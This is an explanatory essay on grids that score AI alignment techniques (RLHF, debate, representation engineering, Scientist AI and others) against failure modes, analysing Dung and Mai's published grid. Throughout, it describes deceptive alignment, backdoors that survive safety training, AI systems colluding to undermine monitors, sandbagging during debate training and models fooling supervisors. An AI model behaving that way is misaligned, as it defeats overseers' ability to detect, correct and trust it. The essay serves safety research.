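# Building grids that rate AI alignment techniques against failure modes: granularity, scoring and expert judgment

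## What a technique-versus-failure-mode grid is and what it is for

A technique-versus-failure-mode grid is a table for comparing methods of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. Each row is a method, each column is a circumstance in which such methods might stop working, and each cell holds a judgment of how badly that circumstance undermines that method. People make these grids to learn whether several methods used together would protect better than one alone, or whether they would all fail at once.

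In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) set seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes in this way. They knew of no earlier study devoted to the question. The two work in philosophy and machine learning at German universities. Their paper appeared in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### Techniques and failure modes

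Each row of the grid is an alignment technique, a training or design method meant to make an AI system behave safely. The most familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a routine step in making chatbots. People rate the model's outputs, and the model learns from the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). If the raters consistently reward harmless answers, the model becomes more likely to give them.

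That works only while raters can recognise a good answer. If a model starts producing arguments too difficult for them to check, they will reward whatever looks right, and training will push the model towards looking right. Even if nobody is ever harmed, the raters' inability to judge is already what Dung and Mai call a failure mode, a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Each failure mode gets one column. A bad mark in a cell therefore means that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, not that it is likely to fail.

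Engineers often use the term "failure mode" differently. In failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in safety engineering, the analyst lists the ways a single component can break. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an alignment mechanism such as RLHF. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment occurs", meaning that the model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The cause is training that rewards outputs which trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for. That method ties each failure mode to one component, whereas a grid's columns have to be conditions that aren't tied to any one technique, so that a rater can assess every technique against them.

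Some failure modes have little to do with the AI system itself. One that Dung and Mai include is unwillingness to accept a safety tax, which is the sacrifice, often of performance, needed to make a system safe. Their example is a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the proposal because better systems are so valuable. A technique can therefore fail simply because nobody uses it. Even a technique with a mathematical proof of safety can have failure modes, because the proof may rest on too narrow a definition of safety, or the provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to want it.

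### Defence in depth and its arithmetic

AI developers have borrowed the principle of defence in depth from other dangerous industries. It means using several protections so that safety holds even if some of them fail, which is why it matters whether techniques fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in depth* defines the principle for nuclear plants as using multiple independent and redundant layers, so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust. A common picture of the idea is a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

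The online magazine Foom reported that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all mention defence in depth in published safety documents. Dung and Mai think the principle suits AI because a catastrophic risk requires an extremely high level of safety, which they doubt any single technique can provide.

Their arithmetic shows what layering can buy. Suppose safety rests on one technique that fails with probability 0.01. Now replace it with ten techniques that are each ten times less reliable, so that each fails with probability 0.1, and suppose that harm requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the joint failure probability (the chance that all the techniques in a set fail together) is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times:

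0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001, or one in ten billion.

If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1. Nine of the ten techniques then add nothing, and the stack is ten times as likely to fail as the single technique it replaced.

Real protections fall somewhere between these extremes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, explains that when two barriers each rarely fail by themselves, even a fairly small chance of a common cause that defeats both can dominate their combined risk. Suppose one condition has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring and defeats all ten techniques. The joint failure probability then rises ten-million-fold, from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand, and the quality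 of the individual techniques hardly affects it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write the same program repeatedly, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. They ran the 48 versions that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. The researchers then grouped the versions in threes and took each trio's majority vote. Average failures fell from about 387 for a single version to about 131 for a trio, and roughly two thirds of the trios never failed.

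So redundancy reduced failures by a factor of about three. Had the versions failed independently, the reduction would have been far larger. Spreading the 115 expected coincidences over the 1,128 possible pairs of versions gives about 0.3 failures per million inputs for a trio. Most of the shared errors came from a few hard or ambiguous parts of the program's specification, and changing the agent or the language did not eliminate them. In a grid, "the specification is ambiguous here" would be a column in which nearly every technique scored badly.

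Alignment techniques can also fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Three techniques failed to remove it, even when combined: RLHF, further training on helpful and honest answers, and training against attacks. The overlap may grow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI systems write, defend and test, cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. That is a concern for any technique in which one model supervises another.

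Unlike an ambiguous specification, a misaligned AI might deliberately make several techniques fail together. *The solution to alignment is many not one*, a 2023 blog post, made an early case for stacking many techniques. It conceded that assuming independent failures was too optimistic, since a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might break them all at once, but replied that such a system would not know exactly which defences it faced. When Foom's article on Dung and Mai appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected more strongly that an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures coincide, so studying their correlation is beside the point. The article's author accepted the criticism.

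The objection seriously weakens any estimate that treats conditions as if they arose by chance. It is less of a problem for the grid as a format, because a builder can add a column for an adversarial system. Dung and Mai, for example, include a column for early deceptive alignment, in which a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training. But such a column still doesn't account for a system that deliberately brings about several of the other conditions.

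### Reading a small grid

The grid below is invented and has two techniques and three conditions. One technique is training on human ratings. The other is a design restriction, in which the developer builds a system that only answers questions and never acts.

| Technique | Raters cannot judge the answers | Developers want systems that act | The system becomes able to manipulate people |
|---|---|---|---|
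| Training on human ratings | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Answers questions, never acts | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

Each row shows the weaknesses of one technique. Ratings help little when raters cannot judge what they are rating, and the question-answering design doesn't help if developers choose something more useful instead. Each column shows whether a single condition would defeat both techniques. In the first two columns, one technique still works where the other fails. In the third, neither works, because a manipulative system could win over its raters during training and could also do harm through its answers alone.

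Reading the grid one column at a time can miss failures that occur when two failure modes combine, though. If raters cannot judge the answers and developers also insist on systems that act, both techniques fail, even though neither column has bad marks for both techniques.

The third column is an example of what Dung and Mai call a general failure mode, one that a wide range of otherwise dissimilar techniques may share. A specific failure mode affects only a narrow family of similar techniques. Their example is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debate depends on truths being easier to argue for than falsehoods. If they are not, debate may fail, but techniques that involve no arguing are unaffected. General failure modes therefore matter more for whether techniques fail together, and all seven of Dung and Mai's columns are general.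 As a result, a technique with many specific weaknesses can score well in the grid, so a row of good marks is poor evidence that a technique is reliable on its own.

### Three uses

A grid is most directly useful for estimating the risk that remains when a developer combines techniques. Touzet and colleagues warn against simply adding up the failure probabilities of separate parts, because safety depends on how the parts interact. A grid shows at least one kind of dependence between techniques, which comes from shared conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that if the available techniques are highly correlated, the chance of a catastrophe is much higher and developers should proceed more cautiously.

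Grids also help in choosing techniques that complement each other. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that plan with an internal model of their surroundings, says that the layers of a defence in depth should rest on partly independent observations, models and authority, rather than merely duplicate one another, so that one corrupted sensor or belief does not defeat them all. At the Large Hadron Collider, this can mean detecting a cooling failure through flow, pressure or temperature, according to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*. In a grid, the equivalent is a pair of alignment techniques whose bad marks fall in different columns. The two must also be compatible, which a grid does not establish. Dung and Mai note that some techniques fit easily into current training methods, while others assume a different kind of training. They also see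 value in keeping a technique in reserve, in case a condition that now looks remote turns out to hold.

Overlap between failures also matters when deciding which research to fund. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails more frequently, provided its failures overlap less with those of other techniques. Suppose the existing technique fails with probability 0.1, and there are two candidates to add to it. The first fails with probability 0.05, but only when the existing technique also fails, so the pair fails with probability 0.05. The second fails with probability 0.3, independently of the existing technique, so that pair fails with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The second candidate is therefore the better addition, even though it fails six times as often as the first.

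### The choices a builder faces

All of these uses depend on how the grid was built, including which techniques were given rows. Dung and Mai include only methods that work through training and design. They leave out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm an imperfectly aligned system can do, though they say such controls belong in a full defence. Adding a row for monitoring to the small grid might give the manipulation column its first good mark.

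Columns can be coarse or fine. For example, "able to manipulate people" could be split into "manipulates its raters during training" and "manipulates its users after release". Someone filling in the grid might then judge that the question-answering design survives the first, since it needs no raters, and that training on human ratings survives the second, if the training finished before the ability appeared. The grid would no longer show the shared failure, even though the techniques hadn't changed.

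The scale matters as well, because "unsafe" can cover a failure probability of 90% or 10%. If both techniques fail 90% of the time under manipulation, and their failures are otherwise independent, they fail together 81% of the time. At 10% each, they fail together 1% of the time. A probability is also of little use unless the builder says what it is the probability of. Suppose a technique fails 90% of the time when a condition holds, and the condition has a 1% chance of holding. The chance that the condition holds and the technique fails is then 0.9%, so a reader who confuses the two figures will be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

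Somebody also has to supply the judgments. Dung and Mai filled all 49 cells through their own analysis, which they describe as highly exploratory and uncertain. Other raters might mark the same cells differently, and a person who has spent years on a technique may rate it more leniently than an outsider would. With several raters, the builder must pool their answers into one value per cell. Suppose three raters put a technique's chance of failure under some condition at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.7. The median is 0.01 and the mean is 0.24. A builder will probably regard the condition as dealt with if they use the median, but not if they use the mean.

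## A published grid of seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai published their grid with a paragraph of reasoning for each technique. Readers can check each mark against that paragraph's claims about how the technique works, and in a few cells the two don't match.

### The techniques in the rows

The seven rows are typical techniques from four influential families of methods. Two of them, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), belong to the family called learning from feedback. RLAIF replaces some or all of RLHF's human raters with an AI evaluator, which judges outputs against written principles called a constitution.

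Three more rows are forms of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people find hard to judge. One is AI debate, in which two systems argue and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge. Another is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor directly trains a more capable model, and the developer hopes the model will end up better at the task than its supervisor. In 2023 experiments that Dung and Mai cite, Burns and colleagues found this effect on some tasks but not all.

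The third form of scalable oversight is iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems on tasks too hard for people to judge. A person splits a difficult question into easier ones, copies of the current AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer without help. This makes it slightly more capable, and the cycle repeats.

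Representation engineering is the only method in the grid that works on a model's internals. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named it in *Representation Engineering*. Researchers show a model material about a concept such as honesty and look for the pattern of internal activity that goes with that concept. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern to change how the model behaves.

The seventh technique, Scientist AI, is an attempt at safety by design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that explains what it observes and answers questions with probabilities attached, but doesn't pursue goals or act in the world.

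### The failure modes in the columns

Dung and Mai identified the seven failure modes by looking for weaknesses in the seven techniques and drawing on the wider literature. They don't regard the list as complete.

- Safety tax (S-TAX): developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of making a system safe.
- Capability development (CAP-DEV): AI systems become extremely capable, or their capabilities grow very fast or in sudden jumps.
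- Early deceptive alignment (DEC-AL): models start pretending to be aligned early in their training, for example so that people will deploy them.
- Collusion (COLL): AI systems work together to undermine safety measures that use one system to monitor, train or control another.
- Emergent misalignment (EM-MIS): somebody creates, by accident or on purpose, the conditions under which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, by Betley and colleagues, the narrow task was writing insecure computer code.
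- Evaluation difficulty (EVAL-DIFF): judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalization (AL-GEN): alignment training carries over to new situations in harmful ways. A model might behave well in situations like those it was trained on and change abruptly in others.

### The grid

Sorted from the fewest bad marks (crosses) to the most, the seven techniques rate as follows:

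| Technique | S-TAX | CAP-DEV | DEC-AL | COLL | EM-MIS | EVAL-DIFF | AL-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AI debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
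| RLAIF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

A tick means the technique does not suffer from the failure mode, a cross means it does, and a question mark means the analysis gave an unclear or mixed result. The marks do not represent stated probabilities.

### From mechanism to mark

RLHF has a tick under collusion because, according to Dung and Mai, all of the training signal comes from people, so the model has no second AI system to collude with. They also consider collusion between the model and its human raters, but dismiss it because in standard practice no small group of people has much influence over the feedback. RLAIF has a cross in the same column because an AI evaluator replaces the people. Researchers have made RLAIF work with an evaluator and a model that started out as the same system, which makes collusion easier to imagine.

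A strict rater could still question RLHF's tick, because the training signal passes through another AI system. In the paper's description, people's ratings first train a reward model to predict those ratings, and the reward model then steers the training. But a model that only gives scores is unlikely to conspire, so the tick seems reasonable.

Debate's tick under early deceptive alignment is harder to defend. It rests on a proof in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), who modelled debate as a contest between two systems before a judge who can consult human judgment only a few times. They showed that, under suitable assumptions, the honest side can win using computation that grows manageably with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation. One requirement is that the systems can write out their reasoning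 in a form that people could check, given enough time. Dung and Mai infer that debate, if successful, can reveal that a system is deceptively aligned.

The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. Their argument holds only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training, for instance by never trying a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to hear. They did not yet know how to guarantee this. A model that is already pretending to be aligned is the kind that might hold back, so a rater who gives debate a tick here has partly assumed that the failure being rated is absent.

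Dung and Mai are stricter with weak-to-strong generalization. They give it a cross for deceptive alignment, even though they grant that a good enough feedback process might prevent deceptive alignment there too.

Debate also has a question mark under safety tax, mainly because its cost is uncertain. A long exchange between several AI systems, with a person deciding the winner, costs more than RLAIF, but an AI judge might replace the person, or a small amount of debate training might be enough. The researchers who made the grid knew of no highly capable system trained through debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to fill that gap with a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class.

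Representation engineering has a tick under emergent misalignment and a cross under dangerous generalization, and both marks follow from its access to the model's internals. Dung and Mai cite evidence that emergent misalignment comes from internal patterns linked to "evil" personas, which the model picks up in pretraining, the first stage of training. A method that finds and changes these patterns could probably guard against the problem. But when developers combine the method with further training, the model may learn to deceive more effectively instead of learning not to.

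Dung and Mai give iterated amplification a tick under capability development and a cross under safety tax, both because a person splits up the tasks. The technique gets the tick because that person in effect decides which skills the AI learns. It gets the cross because having a person split up every task is very expensive. At some point beyond human ability, the splitting would also become too hard for people, which would limit how capable the system could get.

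Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy computing problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They acknowledge that this does not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

Iterated amplification has a tick under emergent misalignment because the problem stems from pretraining, which the technique supposedly does without. In Christiano and colleagues' toy experiments, the AI did begin by answering at random, but they thought that imitating the person's decisions on realistic tasks might take a high-quality language model. Developers make such models by pretraining, so the tick might be wrong for a practical version of the technique.

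### Tallies and conclusions

The 49 cells contain 27 crosses, 19 ticks and 3 question marks. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have six crosses each, RLHF and debate have five each, and representation engineering and iterated amplification have two each. Scientist AI has one cross and two of the three question marks.

Dangerous generalization has the worst ratings in the grid by a clear margin, with six of the seven techniques exposed to it. The exception is Scientist AI, which is supposed to be safe because it has no goals and so doesn't need alignment training to generalize well. Dung and Mai conclude that generalization from alignment training is one of the field's most pressing research areas.

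They also conclude that relying only on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization is very risky. These three are cheap and easy to add to the usual way of building language models, but they share almost all their failure modes. The rows for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are identical, and RLHF differs from them only under collusion. Together, the three have ticks in only two columns, safety tax and collusion.

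Dung and Mai write that combining debate with representation engineering prevents almost all failure modes, and they see a large opportunity if the two techniques are compatible. Their claim relies on what can be called the coverage rule, under which a failure mode counts as dealt with if at least one technique in the set has a tick for it. Representation engineering has ticks for five failure modes, and debate adds a tick for a sixth, early deceptive alignment. Only dangerous generalization is left uncovered, because both techniques have crosses for it.

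So debate adds only one tick to the pair, the doubtful one under early deceptive alignment. If that tick became a cross, the pair would cover only the five columns that representation engineering covers alone. Dung and Mai consider it an open question whether debate works in practice. They call for research on fitting it into standard training, including whether a small amount of debate would be enough to keep early deception from emerging.

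The coverage rule also relies heavily on whichever technique survives. Representation engineering's tick under emergent misalignment means that it could probably suppress the problem, but its tick under collusion means only that collusion doesn't affect how it works. If two debaters agreed to mislead their judge, representation engineering would still work, but nothing in the reasoning for its tick implies that it would stop them. Safety would then depend on representation engineering being good enough by itself. Dung and Mai do assume this, since they explain defence in depth as stacking techniques that are each meant to be sufficient.

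The rule also ignores combinations of failure modes. Representation engineering fails if deceptive alignment emerges early, and debate fails if the debaters collude. These two conditions could easily occur together, because debaters that are only pretending to be aligned have more reason to collude against the judge.

By the coverage rule, the best of the 21 possible pairs is Scientist AI with representation engineering, which covers all seven columns. Seven other pairs cover six columns each, including debate with representation engineering. That pair is the only one of the eight that avoids both Scientist AI and iterated amplification, the two techniques with a cross under safety tax.

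The rule gives that cross too little weight, because adding a cheap technique to an expensive one doesn't make the expensive one cheaper. If developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, only representation engineering is left from the pair that covers all seven columns, and it has crosses under early deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization.

Dung and Mai consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising in theory because they have the fewest failure modes, but they don't expect private companies to accept the cost and risk falling behind competitors. Publicly funded programmes might, if governments gave them enough resources. Dung and Mai find Scientist AI more tractable than iterated amplification because it needs no human annotation and has no obvious limit on its performance. Iterated amplification may need a redesign first.

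It is odd to single out these two, even going by the marks in the table. Representation engineering has as many crosses as iterated amplification (two), and it also has a tick under safety tax.

They ask readers to treat all of these conclusions with care, because the analysis is exploratory and covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes. They expect to revise it as evidence comes in. They call it a proof of concept and claim to have shown that this kind of analysis is feasible and useful.

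### Where the marks and the reasoning differ

Some of the marks need revising even without new evidence, because they conflict with what Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper. The table below compares five cells with their reasoning about each technique and their later discussion of the results.

| Cell | Mark | Reasoning for the technique | Later discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, early deceptive alignment | ✓ | May be prone to it | Only debate and Scientist AI are exempt |
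| Iterated amplification, collusion | ✓ | May be prone to it | No specific comment |
| Scientist AI, capability development | ? | Is a failure mode | No specific comment |
| Representation engineering, dangerous generalization | ✗ | Is a key failure mode | Not prone in one passage, prone in another |
| Representation engineering, safety tax | ✓ | Low cost | Moderate safety tax |

The two cells for iterated amplification matter most. Dung and Mai reason that the technique can still produce AI systems with superhuman abilities, and that such systems, working on different parts of a task, may deceive people or collude with each other. They use the deception column's own label in that sentence, and their later discussion exempts only debate and Scientist AI from early deceptive alignment. Both points weaken a possible defense of the tick for deception, which is that the column concerns deception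 that starts early, when an AI trained this way is still weak.

Iterated amplification's tick for collusion is no easier to defend. Weak-to-strong generalization has a cross in that column on the equally tentative grounds that several AI systems take part, so collusion is possible. By the same standard, iterated amplification should have a cross too.

The question mark for Scientist AI is arguably better than the sentence that contradicts it. Dung and Mai write that the design could remain safe at any level of capability if catastrophe requires an AI that pursues goals and capability doesn't bring goals with it. They doubt both conditions, because goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and even a system without goals might manipulate people or help somebody misuse it. They conclude that capability development is a failure mode, although most of the steps in their argument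 are only claims about what might happen.

A newer paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), bears on the first of these doubts. It proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Scientist AI predictor that causes more than a set level of harm. The guarantee concerns goals that arise inside the predictor, and it doesn't prevent people from building the predictor into a system that acts. A question mark therefore fits better than a tick or a cross.

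The conflict over representation engineering and dangerous generalization looks like a slip. In their discussion, Dung and Mai list early deceptive alignment as a weakness of representation engineering, then say it has none of debate's four weaknesses, which include dangerous generalization. That would mean debate and representation engineering together cover every column, but Dung and Mai claim only that the pair covers almost all of them, and they later write that all techniques but one are prone to dangerous generalization. The cross for representation engineering under dangerous generalization should therefore stand.

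The disagreement over the safety tax is harder to settle. If representation engineering has a moderate safety tax, as stated in the discussion, its tick in that column should perhaps be a question mark like the one for debate. The pair would then have clear ticks in five columns rather than six.

Three marks in the table conflict with the technique-by-technique reasoning. Changing them to match the reasoning brings the totals to 30 crosses, 17 ticks and 2 question marks. Iterated amplification then has four crosses instead of two, Scientist AI has two instead of one, and five techniques rather than four are exposed to early deceptive alignment.

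The conclusion about the three cheap techniques stays the same because none of their marks change. Debate with representation engineering still covers six columns, but the number of pairs that cover exactly six falls from seven to two. The other is RLHF with Scientist AI. Scientist AI with representation engineering still covers all seven.

Only the conclusion about which techniques look best on paper changes. Iterated amplification has four crosses, only one fewer than RLHF or debate, and it is far more expensive than RLHF. The argument for spending public money on techniques that companies won't pay for therefore applies mainly to Scientist AI. Representation engineering has as few crosses as Scientist AI, and companies could already afford it.

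## Choosing what counts as a technique and as a failure mode

Some of the doubtful marks in the seven-by-seven grid come from its headings, so better evidence alone would not settle them. Debate's question mark under safety tax depends partly on whether a person or a cheaper AI judges the exchanges. Its cross under capability development assumes a human judge, who at some point could no longer follow the argument. Dung and Mai compare that judge to a gorilla judging a debate between people. The debate row therefore covers both human and AI judges in one column but only human judges in the other. With a separate row for each kind of judge, a rater could mark the safety tax of each version more confidently.

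### How much one row should cover

A row can stand for a family of methods, a single implementation or a complete recipe for training a system. Families are usually too broad. The grid has three forms of scalable oversight (debate, weak-to-strong generalization and iterated amplification), and they get the same mark in only one of the seven columns, a cross under dangerous generalization. A single row for the family would hide their differences in the other six.

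Narrower labels can still cover different procedures. Dung and Mai use "representation engineering" to cover both directly adding or subtracting patterns of internal activity and circuit breakers, a form of further training that teaches a model to disrupt its own internal patterns in undesirable situations. The row has a cross under dangerous generalization mainly because such training might teach a model to deceive more effectively. That worry applies much less to a version that adjusts the patterns while the model runs, without further training.

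At the other extreme, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares complete proposals, each of which combines a way to make a system capable with a way to keep it safe. Two of them use the same version of iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. One has an overseer periodically inspect the model for signs of deception. The other uses relaxed adversarial training, in which the overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic and training pushes that estimate down.

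Hubinger expects the two versions of iterated amplification to be about equally useful if they work, but they may differ on deception. Inspection at intervals may come too late, after the model has learned to hide what it is doing. Continuous pressure could steer the model away from deception before it starts, or it could produce a model that passes inspection without being safe. If a grid has a single row for iterated amplification, raters have to record both versions' deception risks in one cell.

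Recipes also have a drawback because they share parts. Relaxed adversarial training appears in five of the 11 proposals. If it didn't work, five rows would get low scores, and the grid wouldn't show that one component was responsible.

How much a row should cover therefore depends on the decision the grid is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether to release a system needs to rate the whole recipe, while someone deciding what to add to an existing system needs a separate row for each component. The builder should write down which version of a technique each row covers. Hubinger warns that the 11 descriptions are versions he chose for analysis and that the inventors might not endorse them.

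### Techniques that do not combine

In the seven-by-seven grid, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering fit the usual way of building language models, in which a model learns most of its capabilities in pretraining and developers align it afterwards. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its capabilities and alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new design and new training methods. Dung and Mai think it would take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI is compatible with the other techniques.

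This limits what the coverage rule can establish. By the published marks, none of the six pairs of compatible techniques covers more columns than representation engineering alone. Even all four compatible techniques together leave early deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization uncovered. Any improvement has to come from debate, iterated amplification or Scientist AI, which are the hardest techniques to combine with others.

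When techniques are incompatible, a builder should still keep their rows, because a technique that cannot join the stack may be worth keeping in reserve. A second, smaller table can record which pairs are compatible, so that readers apply the coverage rule only to those.

Some techniques that don't combine within one model can still work side by side. Dung and Mai mention that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for a separate system that does pursue goals, regardless of how that system was built. This use deserves its own row because its marks would differ. The safety tax would probably fall, because the developer keeps the more capable system. Collusion would become a more serious concern, because the Scientist AI would have a second system to collude with. In the published row, the question mark under collusion refers to this guardrail use, but the cross under safety tax refers to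 Scientist AI as a replacement for ordinary systems.

### What kind of fact a column describes

The columns of the seven-by-seven grid describe several kinds of fact, and you would need quite different evidence to check whether each condition held.

| Column | What it is a fact about | How someone could tell that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | Developers | See which costs they accept |
| Capability development | Progress in AI | Compare each generation of models with the last |
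| Early deceptive alignment | The model | Look for behaviour that changes when the model seems unobserved |
| Collusion | Several models together | Give one model a chance to cover for another |
| Emergent misalignment | What people train the model on | Repeat the narrow training and test for bad behaviour elsewhere |
| Evaluation difficulty | Tasks | Compare the effort of judging work with that of producing it |
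| Dangerous generalization | The result of alignment training | Mostly by seeing alignment fail |

Safety tax fits badly with the other failure modes, because a cross in its column means that developers may not use the technique, whereas a cross in any other column means that the technique may not work if they do. Counting the crosses in a row therefore doesn't help anyone who has already decided whether to pay for the technique. A government that has committed to funding Scientist AI can ignore the safety-tax column, and the published grid gives the technique no other crosses. If a company has ruled Scientist AI out on cost, the rest of the row is irrelevant to it.

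Costs also add up when techniques are combined, whereas in the other six columns the coverage rule implies that an extra technique can only help. If five techniques each cut a system's performance by 5%, and the losses compound, performance falls by about 23%. Developers who would have accepted any one of the five might refuse all five together, even though the grid shows five ticks. It would be clearer to remove cost from the failure modes and record separately, for each technique and each combination, whether developers would use it.

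The failure mode "dangerous generalization" has a different problem. When a technique consists of alignment training, asking whether that training generalizes in harmful ways is close to asking whether the technique fails, so almost every such technique will get a cross. Most of the column's six crosses result from this wording, so they are weak evidence that generalization deserves urgent research, though Dung and Mai may well be right that it does.

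The six crosses also don't show that six techniques would fail together. RLHF might produce a model that is honest only in situations like those in its training, and representation engineering might produce a model that is better at lying, but either could happen without the other. To describe a shared condition, the column heading would have to state a common cause, such as "neural networks tend to learn rules that hold only in situations resembling their training". Researchers could test that claim on many networks, and raters could consider which techniques rely on it being false.

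### Two other sets of columns

Hubinger kept cost apart from safety. The overview assesses each proposal in prose, without scores, on four criteria:

- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued the objective of its training, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will the training produce a model that pursues that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its lead?
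- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI?

The two competitiveness criteria usefully divide the safety tax. The human labour in iterated amplification is a training cost, whereas Scientist AI has a cross because the finished system would probably be less capable. Public money could pay people to split up tasks, but it wouldn't by itself make a less capable system more attractive.

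The two alignment criteria would make poor columns for a grid. They are requirements, and two proposals can miss the same requirement for unrelated reasons, so a bad score for both is weak evidence that they would fail together.

A bad mark doesn't necessarily rule out a proposal, either. Hubinger thinks two proposals probably lack outer alignment. One is microscope AI, which would use a model only as a source of knowledge for people to extract. The other is STEM AI, which would train a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics. In both cases, the model that did best at the training task might have harmful aims. Hubinger still doesn't reject either proposal, because tools for inspecting a model's internals might prevent this in practice.

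Another option is to start from a published list of problems. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of the annual survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, counts the research agendas that could address each of 13 problems. The reviewers assigned agendas by their best guess about which problems each would affect if it succeeded. The most agendas, 29, could address goals that generalize wrongly to new situations. Another problem, superintelligence that fools its human supervisors, is matched with 26, and the difficulty of specifying human values with 24. Only one agenda addresses the worry that preventing an AI catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities, and none addresses the worry that the necessary plans may be too complex for people to check.

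These counts measure how much attention a problem gets, while the cells of a grid rate how well techniques protect against it. So there is no contradiction in generalization having both the most agendas in the review and the most crosses in the seven-by-seven grid. The zero is also less alarming than it looks, because that problem overlaps with another on the list. A system can more easily fool people about a plan they cannot check, and 26 agendas already count towards the problem of systems fooling people.

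The review adapted its problems from davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). Davidad proposes much the same remedy for both problems: people should check a formal specification of what a plan must achieve, instead of the plan itself or its apparent consequences.

The original list explained how one research programme, Safeguarded AI, would solve every problem on it if the programme proved feasible. A grid with those problems as columns would favour Safeguarded AI, because its row would start with a proposed solution in every cell. The list also mixes more kinds of statement than Dung and Mai's columns do. It includes a tendency of AI systems to seek resources whatever their goals, the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe system first, and an ethical duty to propose plans that are fair to everyone. The duty cannot be a column, because it isn't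 a condition that could stop a technique from working.

### Testing a column

A good column can be stated without naming a technique. "The person who splits up the tasks makes mistakes" applies only to iterated amplification, so it belongs in the notes for that row. Safety tax comes close to failing this test, because the size of the tax depends on the technique. "Developers will not accept more than a 5% loss of performance" would pass, and raters could give a clear score to any technique whose performance loss is known.

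Someone should also be able to tell whether the condition holds, preferably before the technique fails. Most of the seven columns meet this test in principle. Early deceptive alignment is the hardest of these to detect, because a model that pretends well behaves like an aligned one. The grid's builder should at least say what would count as evidence of it.

Finally, columns shouldn't overlap. To check a pair, the builder can try to describe situations in which each condition holds without the other. Evaluation difficulty and capability development pass this test, because some work is hard to judge even when AI systems are weak, and a very capable system can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks easily.

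Early deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization overlap. If a model pretends to be aligned during training and stops afterwards, its alignment training has generalized dangerously. Dung and Mai use a similar example, a model that learns to pretend to be honest in training, to explain why RLHF gets a cross under dangerous generalization. RLHF may therefore have two crosses for the same failure.

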